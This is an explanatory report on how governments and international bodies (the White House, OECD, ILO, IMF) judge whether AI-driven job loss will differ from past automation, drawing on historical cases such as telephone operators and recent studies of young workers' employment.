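# What governments and international bodies say about whether AI job loss will differ from past automation

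## The argument from past automation and how it can fail

Officials who assess how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs usually start from the history of earlier technologies that took over human work, such as the power loom, the tractor and the computer. These technologies destroyed many jobs and sometimes whole trades, yet total employment recovered. The historical analogy is the argument that AI will affect jobs in the same way, with losses in some occupations but no lasting fall in total employment. In this debate, displacement means the loss of a job or task to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work.

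Four bodies have published prominent assessments of how far the analogy holds. They are the White House; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries; the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work; and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their documents differ in authority. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) was written by a team of White House staff, and five senior officials signed its covering letter a month before their administration left office. The Council of Economic Advisers, which is made up of the president's economists, returned to the subject under a different administration in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The OECD's 2023 assessment appeared in its flagship annual report on labour markets,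 so it is probably the closest of the four to an institutional view. The ILO's 2023 estimate comes from a working paper, which gives its authors' views.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) is an IMF staff discussion note about generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content. The IMF publishes such notes to invite comment and debate. Its cover carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Fund, its board or its management, so attributing the note's numbers to "the IMF" gives them more authority than the IMF gives them.

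### Why employment recovered

When a machine lets each worker produce more, the product costs less to make. If firms compete, the price falls and customers buy more, so the industry may need more workers even though each unit takes less labour. Customers who do not want more of the product spend the money they save on other things, and people whose incomes have risen also spend more, so other industries hire. New kinds of work also appear. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, most American workers now hold jobs that did not exist before 1940, such as software developer or wind turbine technician.

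The price effect can be very strong. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) traces it through two centuries of American manufacturing. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Later the effect ran out. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

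The price elasticity of demand changed in between. This elasticity, written *e* here, is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. In Bessen's model, competition keeps the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by a factor A, the price falls by the same factor. With a constant elasticity, customers then buy A^e times as much. Each worker makes A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of A^(e−1).

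Suppose 100 workers in a trade each make 10 units a day, and a machine doubles output per worker and halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1.5, customers buy about 2,830 units a day instead of 1,000. At 20 units per worker, the trade needs about 141 people, so employment rises by 41%. If e is 0.5, customers buy only about 1,410 units, which takes about 71 workers, so employment falls by 29%. If e is 1, employment doesn't change. Faster technical progress therefore speeds up hiring when e is above 1 and job cuts when e is below 1.

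Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity of demand for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Doubling output per worker in cotton would more than double employment at the 1810 elasticity but nearly halve it at the 1995 one. He argues that elasticity fell because people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth was expensive, they bought it only for the uses that mattered most, such as a first set of clothes. Each price cut made further uses worthwhile, such as curtains, until people had most of what they wanted and bought little more when prices fell again.

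The formula covers only one trade and holds wages and incomes fixed. It also assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers, which a monopolist does not have to do. Bessen adds that his model leaves out close substitutes, the business cycle and new products, and that foreign competition pushed employment below his estimates in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. The formula also does not show whether the people a growing trade hires are the ones who lost their jobs.

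The most serious gap for AI is that the formula assumes a worker remains whose output the machine multiplies. If the machine does the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no demand for people. Bessen considered such complete replacement rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. But he was writing before generative AI, about systems that failed badly at many things people do, and he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years.

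### The telephone operators

Bessen (2019) warned in *Automation and Jobs* that workers may have to change industry and occupation even where total employment holds up. American telephone exchanges provide unusually detailed evidence of how people fare when this happens. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company and by then the country's largest employer, installed dial equipment across more than half of the network, and callers began to connect their own local calls.

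Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that telephone service switched from operators to dial one city at a time. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, and similar cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The two economists dated the switches using an AT&T archive document and a search of some 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940.

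Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to make two comparisons. The first compares successive groups of women aged 16 to 25, before and after their city's change, with women of the same age in cities that had not changed. The second follows individual operators for ten years and compares them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Women are normally hard to trace between censuses because most took a new surname on marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same woman in the next census.

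Women who were already operators lost out. Ten years later, those whose city had switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about one-third from the normal rate of staying in the job. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, and the gap was about 7 points for women who had been over 25 at the start. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey from the time had similar results. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had work in other industries, many of them after unemployment and on lower wages.

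Women who reached working age later did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% after a change to dial, but the share of all young women in work hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points from a base of about 40%. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points. Increases of 0.5 points in the share working as typists and secretaries and 0.8 points in the share in restaurant work offset most of that fall. The average pay level of their occupations fell by about 1%.

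Feigenbaum and Gross's employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out, at the usual 5% level, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. The lost jobs equaled 0.66% of the young women in the sample, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points.

Feigenbaum and Gross think these women found work because employers came up with new uses for workers whom the exchanges no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Savings on telephone calls do not explain the new jobs, because rates usually went up after a change to dial, and the new system probably saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Their argument rests partly on eliminating other explanations, and their data are too thin to rule out a 10% rise or fall in wages.

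Young women's employment fell after the change to dial in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, so the recovery depended on other employers being able to hire. It probably also mattered that dial equipment replaced operators but not typists or restaurant workers. A technology that automated all three kinds of work within a few years would have closed off the jobs these women moved into. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that telephone automation affected a small share of total employment compared with software, robots or AI. They reply that it clearly replaced labour and eliminated local operators' jobs more abruptly than is likely for most jobs now at risk, and that local economies still adjusted.

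### Five questions inside one comparison

Whether AI will be like past automation is too broad a question for a case like this, where the answer depends on which women one follows. It can be divided into five narrower questions, and a government or international body can accept the comparison on some and reject it on others.

1. **Does total employment recover?** This is the core of the historical analogy, and the question on which the record is most reassuring.
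2. **Do displaced workers recover?** They may not, even when total employment does. The Executive Office of the President team cited research on American workers who lost jobs through events such as plant closures. Ten or more years later, their earnings were still at least 10% below their previous level.
3. **Which workers are hit?** Nineteenth-century factory machinery undercut skilled artisans and created openings for less skilled workers. Computers did the reverse in the late twentieth century. Economists call the later pattern skill-biased technical change: it raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones.
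4. **How fast does change come?** Inventors had a working dial system in the 1890s, but AT&T did not finish installing dial equipment until 1978. In a separate study of the company, Feigenbaum and Gross traced the delay to the many other activities that depended on the operator's work, and to the fact that automatic switching paid only in larger markets. Slow change gives people time to train for something else.
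5. **Will people keep tasks they do better than machines?** Would-be operators could become typists because no machine of the 1930s could turn speech into a finished letter. The 2016 White House team raised the possibility that AI will wear away such advantages until it substitutes for much of human work, a scenario they called speculative.

### What an exposure figure measures

The best-known numbers in this debate are not direct answers to any of these questions. Many of them measure exposure, which is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks in an occupation. Researchers usually estimate it with a task-based approach, treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks and asking which of them a machine can do. ILO and IMF researchers, for instance, both score occupations for exposure, though by different methods.

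The 2016 White House team judged that self-driving vehicles threatened 30 to 40% of school-bus driver jobs but 60 to 100% of jobs driving transit and intercity buses. The school-bus figure was lower because those drivers also look after children, while intercity bus drivers do little besides drive.

An estimate of this kind is not a forecast of job loss. Employers may take years or decades to adopt a machine that already works. A worker who has some tasks automated may keep the job and get more done, and if lower prices raise demand enough, employers may hire more people. The White House team warned that their count of threatened driving jobs was "not a net calculation", because it left out any new jobs. Such an estimate can also understate the harm, since displaced drivers would look for other work and could push down wages in occupations that involve no driving.

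Company records show that in the 1910s AT&T projected that dial equipment would cut the number of telephone operators in large cities by up to 80%. The projection was about right for operators, but it did not address whether the next generation of young women would find work.

Early research on AI and employment is inconclusive. Of the studies the Council of Economic Advisers reviewed in January 2026, one found employment falling among early-career workers in exposed occupations such as coding and customer service. Another found no correlation between exposure and unemployment. A third found job losses in sectors where AI can directly replace people and gains in others that rely on tasks AI can do.

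## The White House in 2016 and 2026

In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President largely accepted the comparison between AI and past automation. It wrote that AI-driven automation "may not be so different" from earlier waves, and its main example was farming. Almost half of American workers had farm jobs in 1870. By 2016 fewer than 2% did, yet the country produced more food than it consumed and unemployment was below 5%. The office added that, over long periods, 90 to 95% of Americans who wanted a job at any given time could find one.

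They found that different kinds of workers had lost out at different times. Factory machinery had undercut skilled artisans, whereas computers took over predictable work such as filing and assembly and raised demand for people who solve problems. The team cited the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, who attributed about 60% of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to this change in tasks. The team expected AI to follow the same pattern as computers for the next decade or so.

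### The 47%, the 9% and job churn

The Executive Office of the President relied on two outside estimates of the share of jobs at risk. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace within roughly ten or twenty years. They combined the answers with employment figures and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at risk. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in a 2016 working paper for the OECD, put the figure at 9%. They objected to treating whole occupations as replaceable, because machines take over tasks and few occupations consist only of tasks a machine can do.

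The choice of unit can produce such a gap. Suppose 100 people have the title of bookkeeper, and 80 of them also spend much of the week advising clients, which software cannot do. A researcher who scores the whole occupation may count all 100 jobs as at risk, while one who looks at each worker's tasks counts 20. Like other exposure figures, neither estimate is a forecast of job loss.

The team then compared these estimates with job churn, the normal loss and creation of jobs as businesses shrink, close, open and grow. Every three months, about 6% of American jobs disappear this way and slightly more appear. They wrote that the economy had repeatedly handled change on this scale.

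The arithmetic seems to support them. Under the larger estimate, 47% of jobs would be lost, which is about 1.2% a quarter if spread evenly over ten years and about 0.6% over twenty. Even losses that large would raise the normal rate of job destruction by only a tenth to a fifth. Losses under the 9% estimate would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a quarter.

But losing jobs to normal churn is different from losing them to automation. At 6% a quarter, businesses destroy jobs equal to 240% of total employment in ten years, which is possible only because other businesses keep creating jobs, many of them of the same kind. A cook whose restaurant closes can apply to the next one that opens. If a machine takes over cooking, the new restaurant won't need a cook either. The losses could also come faster than an even spread implies. If half of the 47% fell within two years, the loss would be about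 2.9% a quarter, adding nearly half to normal churn.

The team conceded that the outcome would depend on how fast the changes came and how much of the job loss fell on occupations that are hard to leave. It gave truck and delivery drivers as an example of a vulnerable group. The drivers earned more than other workers with the same education, and the team thought they might not regain that advantage without help learning new skills.

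Trade with China is a useful precedent for losses concentrated in particular areas. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, drew the parallel with AI in a blog post. Overall US unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports could damage employment and wages in exposed American areas for a long time. National churn figures would not have shown that damage. The 2016 team cited Autor, Dorn and Hanson's work as a warning about AI.

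The churn argument is still in use. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that AI would be "just another one of those sorts of changes" in a country that destroys about 4.8 million jobs a month and creates about 5 million. His monthly counts are not comparable with the 2016 team's quarterly rate, but the same objection applies to both.

### Where the 2016 team were less reassuring

The Executive Office of the President team did not expect displaced workers to recover the way the whole economy does. It cited Davis and von Wachter (2011), who found that these workers' pay was still down at least 10% a decade after they lost their jobs. The team inferred that many of them could neither use their old skills in the available jobs nor retrain for them. The evidence covers job loss from causes such as plant closures and company moves, so it does not isolate the effect of automation. The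 findings do fit the experience of the telephone operators who were already in the job when dial equipment arrived.

A box in the 2016 report, headed "The End of Work?", describes how AI could break the pattern of past automation. Earlier machines replaced human strength or sped up calculation, and people kept the work that needed thought. AI might take over thinking too. The question would then be whether the technology helps many workers at all, rather than which ones it helps. The team noted that AI was already improving at translation, basic writing and composing music. If production needed little human labour, they wrote, society might have to distribute income in some way other than through pay. They called this scenario speculative and concluded that AI might well develop as earlier technologies had.

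Between these extremes, the team argued that "technology is not destiny" and that policy would largely decide the outcome. As evidence, they compared rich countries, which had adopted similar technology over four decades with different results. Inequality had risen more in the United States than in other major advanced economies, and the share of men of prime working age who had or wanted a job had fallen more steeply than almost anywhere else. Other OECD countries spent an average of 0.6% of national income on training, job-search help and similar programmes in 2014. The United States spent 0.1%, less than half its share thirty years earlier. The team recommended more education and training, stronger unemployment insurance, and wage insurance for people moving to new jobs. If displacement became widespread, they wanted the government to consider measures to create jobs.

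The comparison is good evidence that technology alone does not determine how countries share the gains. It is weaker evidence that any particular programme works, because these countries differ in many ways besides their training budgets. The evidence also comes from decades when employers still needed most people. Training helps a displaced driver only if there is other work that machines cannot do as well or as cheaply.

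### The forecasts ten years on

Total employment has held up. In ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), a writer at the technology think tank recalls winning a public bet made ten years earlier against predictions of mass displacement. The writer had bet that by June 2025 unemployment would be below 7.5% and more than 60% of adults would be working or looking for work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also judged AI's effects on the labour market small and mixed so far. This is only a mild test of the analogy, because for most of the decade AI could do little of the work that people are paid for.

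Using Frey and Osborne's scores, the 2016 team calculated that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31% of those paying $20 to $40 and 4% of those paying more. Their chart labels the same numbers as the median probability of automation, a different quantity, so the percentages are best read as a ranking. For some years the labour market moved in the predicted direction. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that employment had fallen in low- and middle-paid occupations and grown in highly paid ones, and that retail sales jobs had fallen by 25% in a decade. They suggested technology as a possible cause. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that this shift toward well-paid work appeared only in the late 2010s.

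SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, sees some evidence that generative AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers, a group the 2016 ranking treated as fairly safe. The 2016 team reported that only 1% of Americans with a bachelor's degree or more held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 44% of those who had not finished high school.

Their driving estimate is harder to judge. The team multiplied the number of jobs in each driving occupation by the share they thought automated vehicles could replace, which gave a total of 2.2 to 3.1 million threatened jobs out of 3.7 million. More than half of these, 1.34 to 1.68 million, were in heavy trucking, where the team thought 80 to 100% of 1.68 million jobs could be replaced. The rest were in delivery vans, buses, taxis and ride-sharing. People still drive most American trucks and buses, but the team set no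 deadline and had allowed "years or decades" for adoption, so the slow start does not refute the estimate.

The team's 2016 forecast about which tasks people would keep has held up worst. The team wrote that AI could not replicate creativity, human judgment, or social or general intelligence, and expected jobs that relied on creativity and social skills to thrive. Systems that write, draw and program have since weakened the claim about creativity, though the best people still have an advantage. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers in 2016, told the Axios reporter Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that AI's economic research is "still not as creative and exciting as the best humans". Irwin added that what counts as routine analysis changes with each new version of the leading models.

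In its covering letter, the team also called it unlikely that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 gave a 14% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. In that scenario, AI could run a film studio and outperform every software engineer, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). The survey counted an ability only once a machine could do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person. The economists therefore thought slower progress more likely, but the 2016 forecast looks less secure than it did.

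### What Furman says now

Furman signed the 2016 letter. That year he said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. American productivity growth had slowed from 2.5% a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0% in the decade after 2005. As late as July 2024, he wrote in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (Furman, 2024) that work had changed "surprisingly little" in fifteen years, apart from the move to working from home. Two years later he signed a statement, reported by Axios, in which economists and others said that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, or by 2036.

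In October 2026 Furman told Irwin that if he ran the Council again and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. A week later, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of about 35 had done. He thought AI could do 95% of the work he did as a junior staffer in the 1990s, which included tracking data and drafting memos and speeches. He thought the chair's job was safer because it consists mostly of meetings, testimony and persuasion.

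Furman therefore argues that the risk of being replaced by AI depends on a worker's tasks, not on education or seniority. He points out that the National Economic Council, another White House office, hires similar people but has them run meetings and build coalitions, so he expects its junior staff to be safer than even some senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers. He doubts that measures of AI exposure capture such differences. He thinks AI could replace current and future PhDs, whereas the 2016 forecast centred on low-paid workers.

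Irwin (2026) collected the replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, argued that its work depends on judging the mood of a meeting and fitting data to a president's agenda. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's junior staff had gone on to senior posts, which others could not do in the same way if AI took the junior jobs. Furman replied that he was not certain he was right, but that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" could keep people from facing the problem. His claim is a thought experiment about what AI could do, and he treats whether it should replace staff as a separate question.

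Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, disagreed. He had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists, because faster and better research increased demand for it. Two offices are thin evidence, but the Council relied on the same argument in 2026.

### The Council's 2026 reports

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers based its short-run case on Jevons' paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal had led people to burn more of it, because they found new uses for the cheaper power. The Council argued that the same could happen to labour, provided that AI makes workers substantially more productive, firms pass the savings on in lower prices, and demand then grows faster than the labour needed for each unit falls. The last condition is the same as the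 requirement in Bessen's model that the price elasticity of demand exceed 1, which cotton, steel and cars all eventually stopped meeting.

Most of the Council's examples concern coal, water, electricity and road space. Its one example about AI and jobs is radiology, where employment is historically high despite predictions that AI would replace radiologists. The Council wrote only that the paradox "may be occurring" there. The comparison with coal also fails where a machine does the whole job and no worker is needed, because even a more efficient steam engine still burned coal.

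The Council based its longer-term view on precedent. It argued that steam power, electricity, computers and the internet ultimately led to higher employment and earnings, and that new occupations replaced farm jobs as farming fell from 43% of US employment in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015. It then named two ways AI could be an exception. AI might develop agency, meaning it could work as independently as people do, or it might raise productivity dramatically without creating new demand for labour. The Council did not say how likely either was. Its discussion of labour also did not cover what happens to workers who lose their jobs, which the 2016 team had discussed at length.

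Some of the Council's own data are relevant to the first exception. In January it judged that AI agents could not carry out substantial projects alone or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. It also reported that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. By November, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman, 2026) described a system Furman had built that chooses a research question, finds data, runs the analysis, writes a paper and submits it to its own referees. Given one sentence about Britain's minimum wage, it produced 90 pages in three hours, while he taught a class and had lunch. A person still set the topic, but the system then carried out a substantial project alone.

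The Council analyzed only "narrow" or "specialized" AI. It left out the most extreme case, artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI able to do all the intellectual tasks people can), which it called an important subject for further study. It did cite a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI that could do every human task raises economic growth to 45% a year. It also acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google aim to build general AI or something beyond it. The Council's reassurance about jobs therefore applies only if these companies fail or take a long time. In 2016 the White House team had at least described what full substitution might mean for workers. The Council's January report also had a political purpose. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) noted that the report argued for the president's AI policies.

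The Economic Report of the President, which the Council of Economic Advisers prepares each year, followed in April. Its AI chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the January discussion of labour almost word for word, including the three conditions, the two exceptions and the exclusion of general AI. Elsewhere in the volume, *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) reports that private job growth slowed from 85,000 a month in 2024 to 25,000 in 2025, and links the slowdown to lower immigration and a falling vacancy rate. The Council's public summary of the volume describes the AI chapter as a catalogue of the technology's rapid development and of American leadership, without mentioning jobs in that description.

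## The OECD: no fall in demand for labour so far

In its *Employment Outlook*, the OECD (2023) wrote that its members "may be on the verge of a technological revolution" in the workplace. The chapter on jobs in the same volume is titled *Artificial intelligence and jobs: No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)*. The two positions are compatible because the warning is about what AI might do, while the chapter reviews studies of what it had already done. Almost all the data in those studies come from before generative AI.

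Green (2023), who wrote the jobs chapter, starts from the historical analogy, which economists and policy makers had broadly accepted. He then argues that AI differs from earlier machines, which mostly took over routine tasks that follow rules someone can write down. AI learns from data, so it can also handle tasks for which nobody can write the rules, such as diagnosing a patient or deciding whether to lend to a customer. These tasks, which economists call non-routine cognitive tasks, make up much of the work in medicine, finance and law. People train for years to do this work, and it had seemed safe from automation. The OECD's summary of the volume names two more differences: AI will affect nearly every sector and occupation, and it is developing at unprecedented speed.

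Like Bessen, Green weighs the work that machines take over (the "displacement effect") against the hiring that follows when lower costs raise demand (the "productivity effect"). He adds a "reinstatement effect", the new tasks that the technology itself creates. For example, if a warehouse installs shelves that move to the worker, someone has to maintain them. Theory alone cannot show which effect is largest, so Green does not conclude that employment must fall.

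Automation that saves little money may be the worst for workers. A machine barely cheaper than a worker still replaces that worker, but leaves almost no savings to raise demand elsewhere. Green notes that many countries tax labour more heavily than capital, which encourages firms to automate even when the savings are small.

### AI exposure and the 27% figure

The 2023 *Employment Outlook* contains two measures that people often confuse. One is exposure to AI, which is highest among managers and professionals. The other is the share of jobs in occupations at high risk of automation, which are largely manual.

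The exposure measure comes from the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans. They took nine applications of AI, such as image recognition, and measured each one's progress between 2010 and 2015 using scores from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. For each application, they asked 200 online gig workers whether it could be used for various human abilities, such as near vision. For each ability, they multiplied the share who said yes by the application's progress score, then added up the results for all nine applications. If 60% of respondents thought image recognition could be used for near vision, and image recognition had a progress score of 0.5, it would add 0.3 to the total for near vision. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities with high totals.

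Georgieff and Hyee extended the measure to 23 countries using an international survey of adult skills. Business professionals, managers, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals were the most exposed. Cleaners, farm labourers and kitchen assistants were among the least exposed. The scores are based on gig workers' opinions and on AI progress up to 2015, but Green reports that similar occupations are the most exposed in newer estimates that cover language models. He adds that a firm will probably always need a human in charge for legal and ethical reasons, however many of a chief executive's tasks AI can do.

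The 27% figure comes from a separate 2021 survey, in which Lassébie and Quintini asked AI experts how far AI, robots and other automation technologies could replicate 98 skills and abilities. Lassébie and Quintini then scored each occupation by averaging the ratings for the skills it uses, weighted by importance. Green counts the top quarter of occupations as at the highest risk. On average across the OECD countries in the sample, those occupations accounted for 27% of employment in 2019.

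That definition almost guarantees a result near 25%. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the top quarter would contain exactly 25% of jobs, however much the experts thought machines could do. The figure is useful for comparing countries, but not for judging how many jobs machines threaten. The share is lowest in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and highest in Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported another definition, under which a high-risk job uses more than 25 of about 100 skills that experts consider easy to automate. The total would then depend on the experts' ratings, but Green's notes describe the top-quarter definition.

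The 27% figure covers the risk from "all automation technologies including AI", not from AI alone, according to the OECD's *Employment Outlook* summary page. The occupations at highest risk include construction, mining, farming and fishing, while management is among those at lowest risk. Managers can be highly exposed to AI and still have a low risk of automation because their jobs also need skills that machines cannot yet replicate. The earlier 9% estimate came from an OECD working paper that used a different method, so the two figures do not show that the risk tripled.

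### The evidence behind "no signs"

Most of the studies Green reviews compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, industries or places. Felten, Raj and Seamans found no effect of exposure on US employment growth between 2010 and 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect across American industries and local labour markets up to 2017, or across occupations up to 2018. Georgieff and Hyee's estimate for a group of OECD countries was positive but not significant. But exposed occupations grew faster where people used computers heavily, which suggests that skilled workers benefited.

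The OECD also surveyed employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, covering 5,300 workers in 2,000 firms according to RTÉ. Most firms that had adopted AI said it had not changed their number of employees. Slightly more reported a fall than a rise, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three in five workers feared losing their job to AI within ten years. In a much larger US Census Bureau survey, 26% of the firms using AI said it had increased their employment and fewer than 10% said it had reduced it. These figures leave out jobs lost when firms that don't use AI lose customers to firms that do.

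According to Green, only two studies try to separate the displacement effect from the productivity effect, and displacement was larger in both. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms more exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills. They also found strong growth in jobs requiring AI skills, which may be why they found no fall in total employment. Grennan and Michaely found that stock analysts were more likely to leave the profession if they covered companies with a lot of public data, which AI can analyse easily.

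Green attributes the small overall effect mainly to how few firms used AI. Only 3.2% of American firms did between 2016 and 2018, and in the European countries he cites the share ranged from 2% in Latvia to 23% in Ireland. Because so few firms used AI, the absence of job losses is weak evidence about the future. If AI had cut employment by 10% at 3.2% of firms, and those firms were of average size, total employment would have fallen by about 0.3%, which few of the studies could have detected.

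Green's other explanation is that firms would rather let staff leave than dismiss them. A Canadian car-parts maker, for example, adopted AI to cut custom metal moulds and reduced its workforce through planned retirements. Firms may also keep people on in case the AI works less well than expected. Avoiding layoffs spares existing workers the lasting loss of earnings that often follows, but it leaves fewer openings for people looking for their first job. If Green is right, the early harm from AI should appear as reduced hiring and affect young people first.

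### The 2026 Outlook on young workers

Total employment was still strong three years later. *From resilience to risk* (2026), the first chapter of the OECD's 2026 *Employment Outlook*, reports an average employment rate of 72.1%, a historic high, and unemployment of 4.9%. Young graduates were doing worse, and the gap between their unemployment rate and that of the whole working-age population had widened in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States.

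The OECD judged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had so far played a limited role, mainly because of timing. The gap for graduates began to widen before the pandemic and did not visibly change course when firms started to use language models intensively, which the OECD dates to between mid-2023 and early 2024. Among young people without degrees, the American gap began to rise in early 2024, which would fit an effect of AI. But the Australian gap began to fall that year, and the Canadian and euro area gaps barely moved.

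The OECD also compared new job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models with those in the least exposed fifth, and found no break at the end of 2023. Postings in exposed occupations had fallen during the pandemic, recovered, and fallen again when inflation and interest rates rose. American postings for junior jobs also showed no break. The OECD suggests that exposed occupations suffer more in any slowdown because many are in sectors such as finance and information, and that employers cut entry-level hiring first. It also points to excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic and to digital work moving abroad.

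The timing argument is strong evidence that AI did not start the trend, but much weaker evidence that AI is not adding to it now. A technology that spreads gradually need not cause a sudden break, especially in data that the OECD averaged over four quarters. The date is also uncertain, because the OECD inferred it from the hiring of LinkedIn members with AI skills. A law firm, for example, can give its staff a chatbot without hiring an AI specialist. Green made a similar objection in 2023 to measuring AI adoption through job postings. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary and accepts that broad averages may hide substantial effects in particular occupations.

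### Studies of American jobs since 2022

Researchers looking for those effects mostly use the same kind of comparison as the studies Green reviewed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the results so far inconclusive.

The best-known example is a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young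 workers came from firms hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

The study's earlier headline figures were 13% and then, in the November 2025 version, 16%. Those estimates adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so comparing them with the latest figure of 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. On the current measure, it widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

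The 19% gap can reflect young people choosing different occupations as well as jobs disappearing, so it does not mean that 19% of their jobs are gone. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, although it grew for every older group.

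Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have isolated AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Still, an ordinary slowdown does not easily explain two of their findings. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The lack of a gap among older workers is weaker evidence of an AI effect, because employers also cut junior hiring first in ordinary downturns.

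This differs from what happened at the telephone exchanges, where existing operators bore most of the losses and the next generation of young women largely found other work. With AI, existing workers seem to be keeping their jobs, so the outcome depends largely on whether young people who would have entered exposed occupations do as well as those women did. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that many do not at first. Employment among graduates from the most exposed college majors was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

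Unemployment figures are more mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs at a faster rate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held after including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A graduate who settles for a badly paid job is not unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide losses in the most exposed fields.

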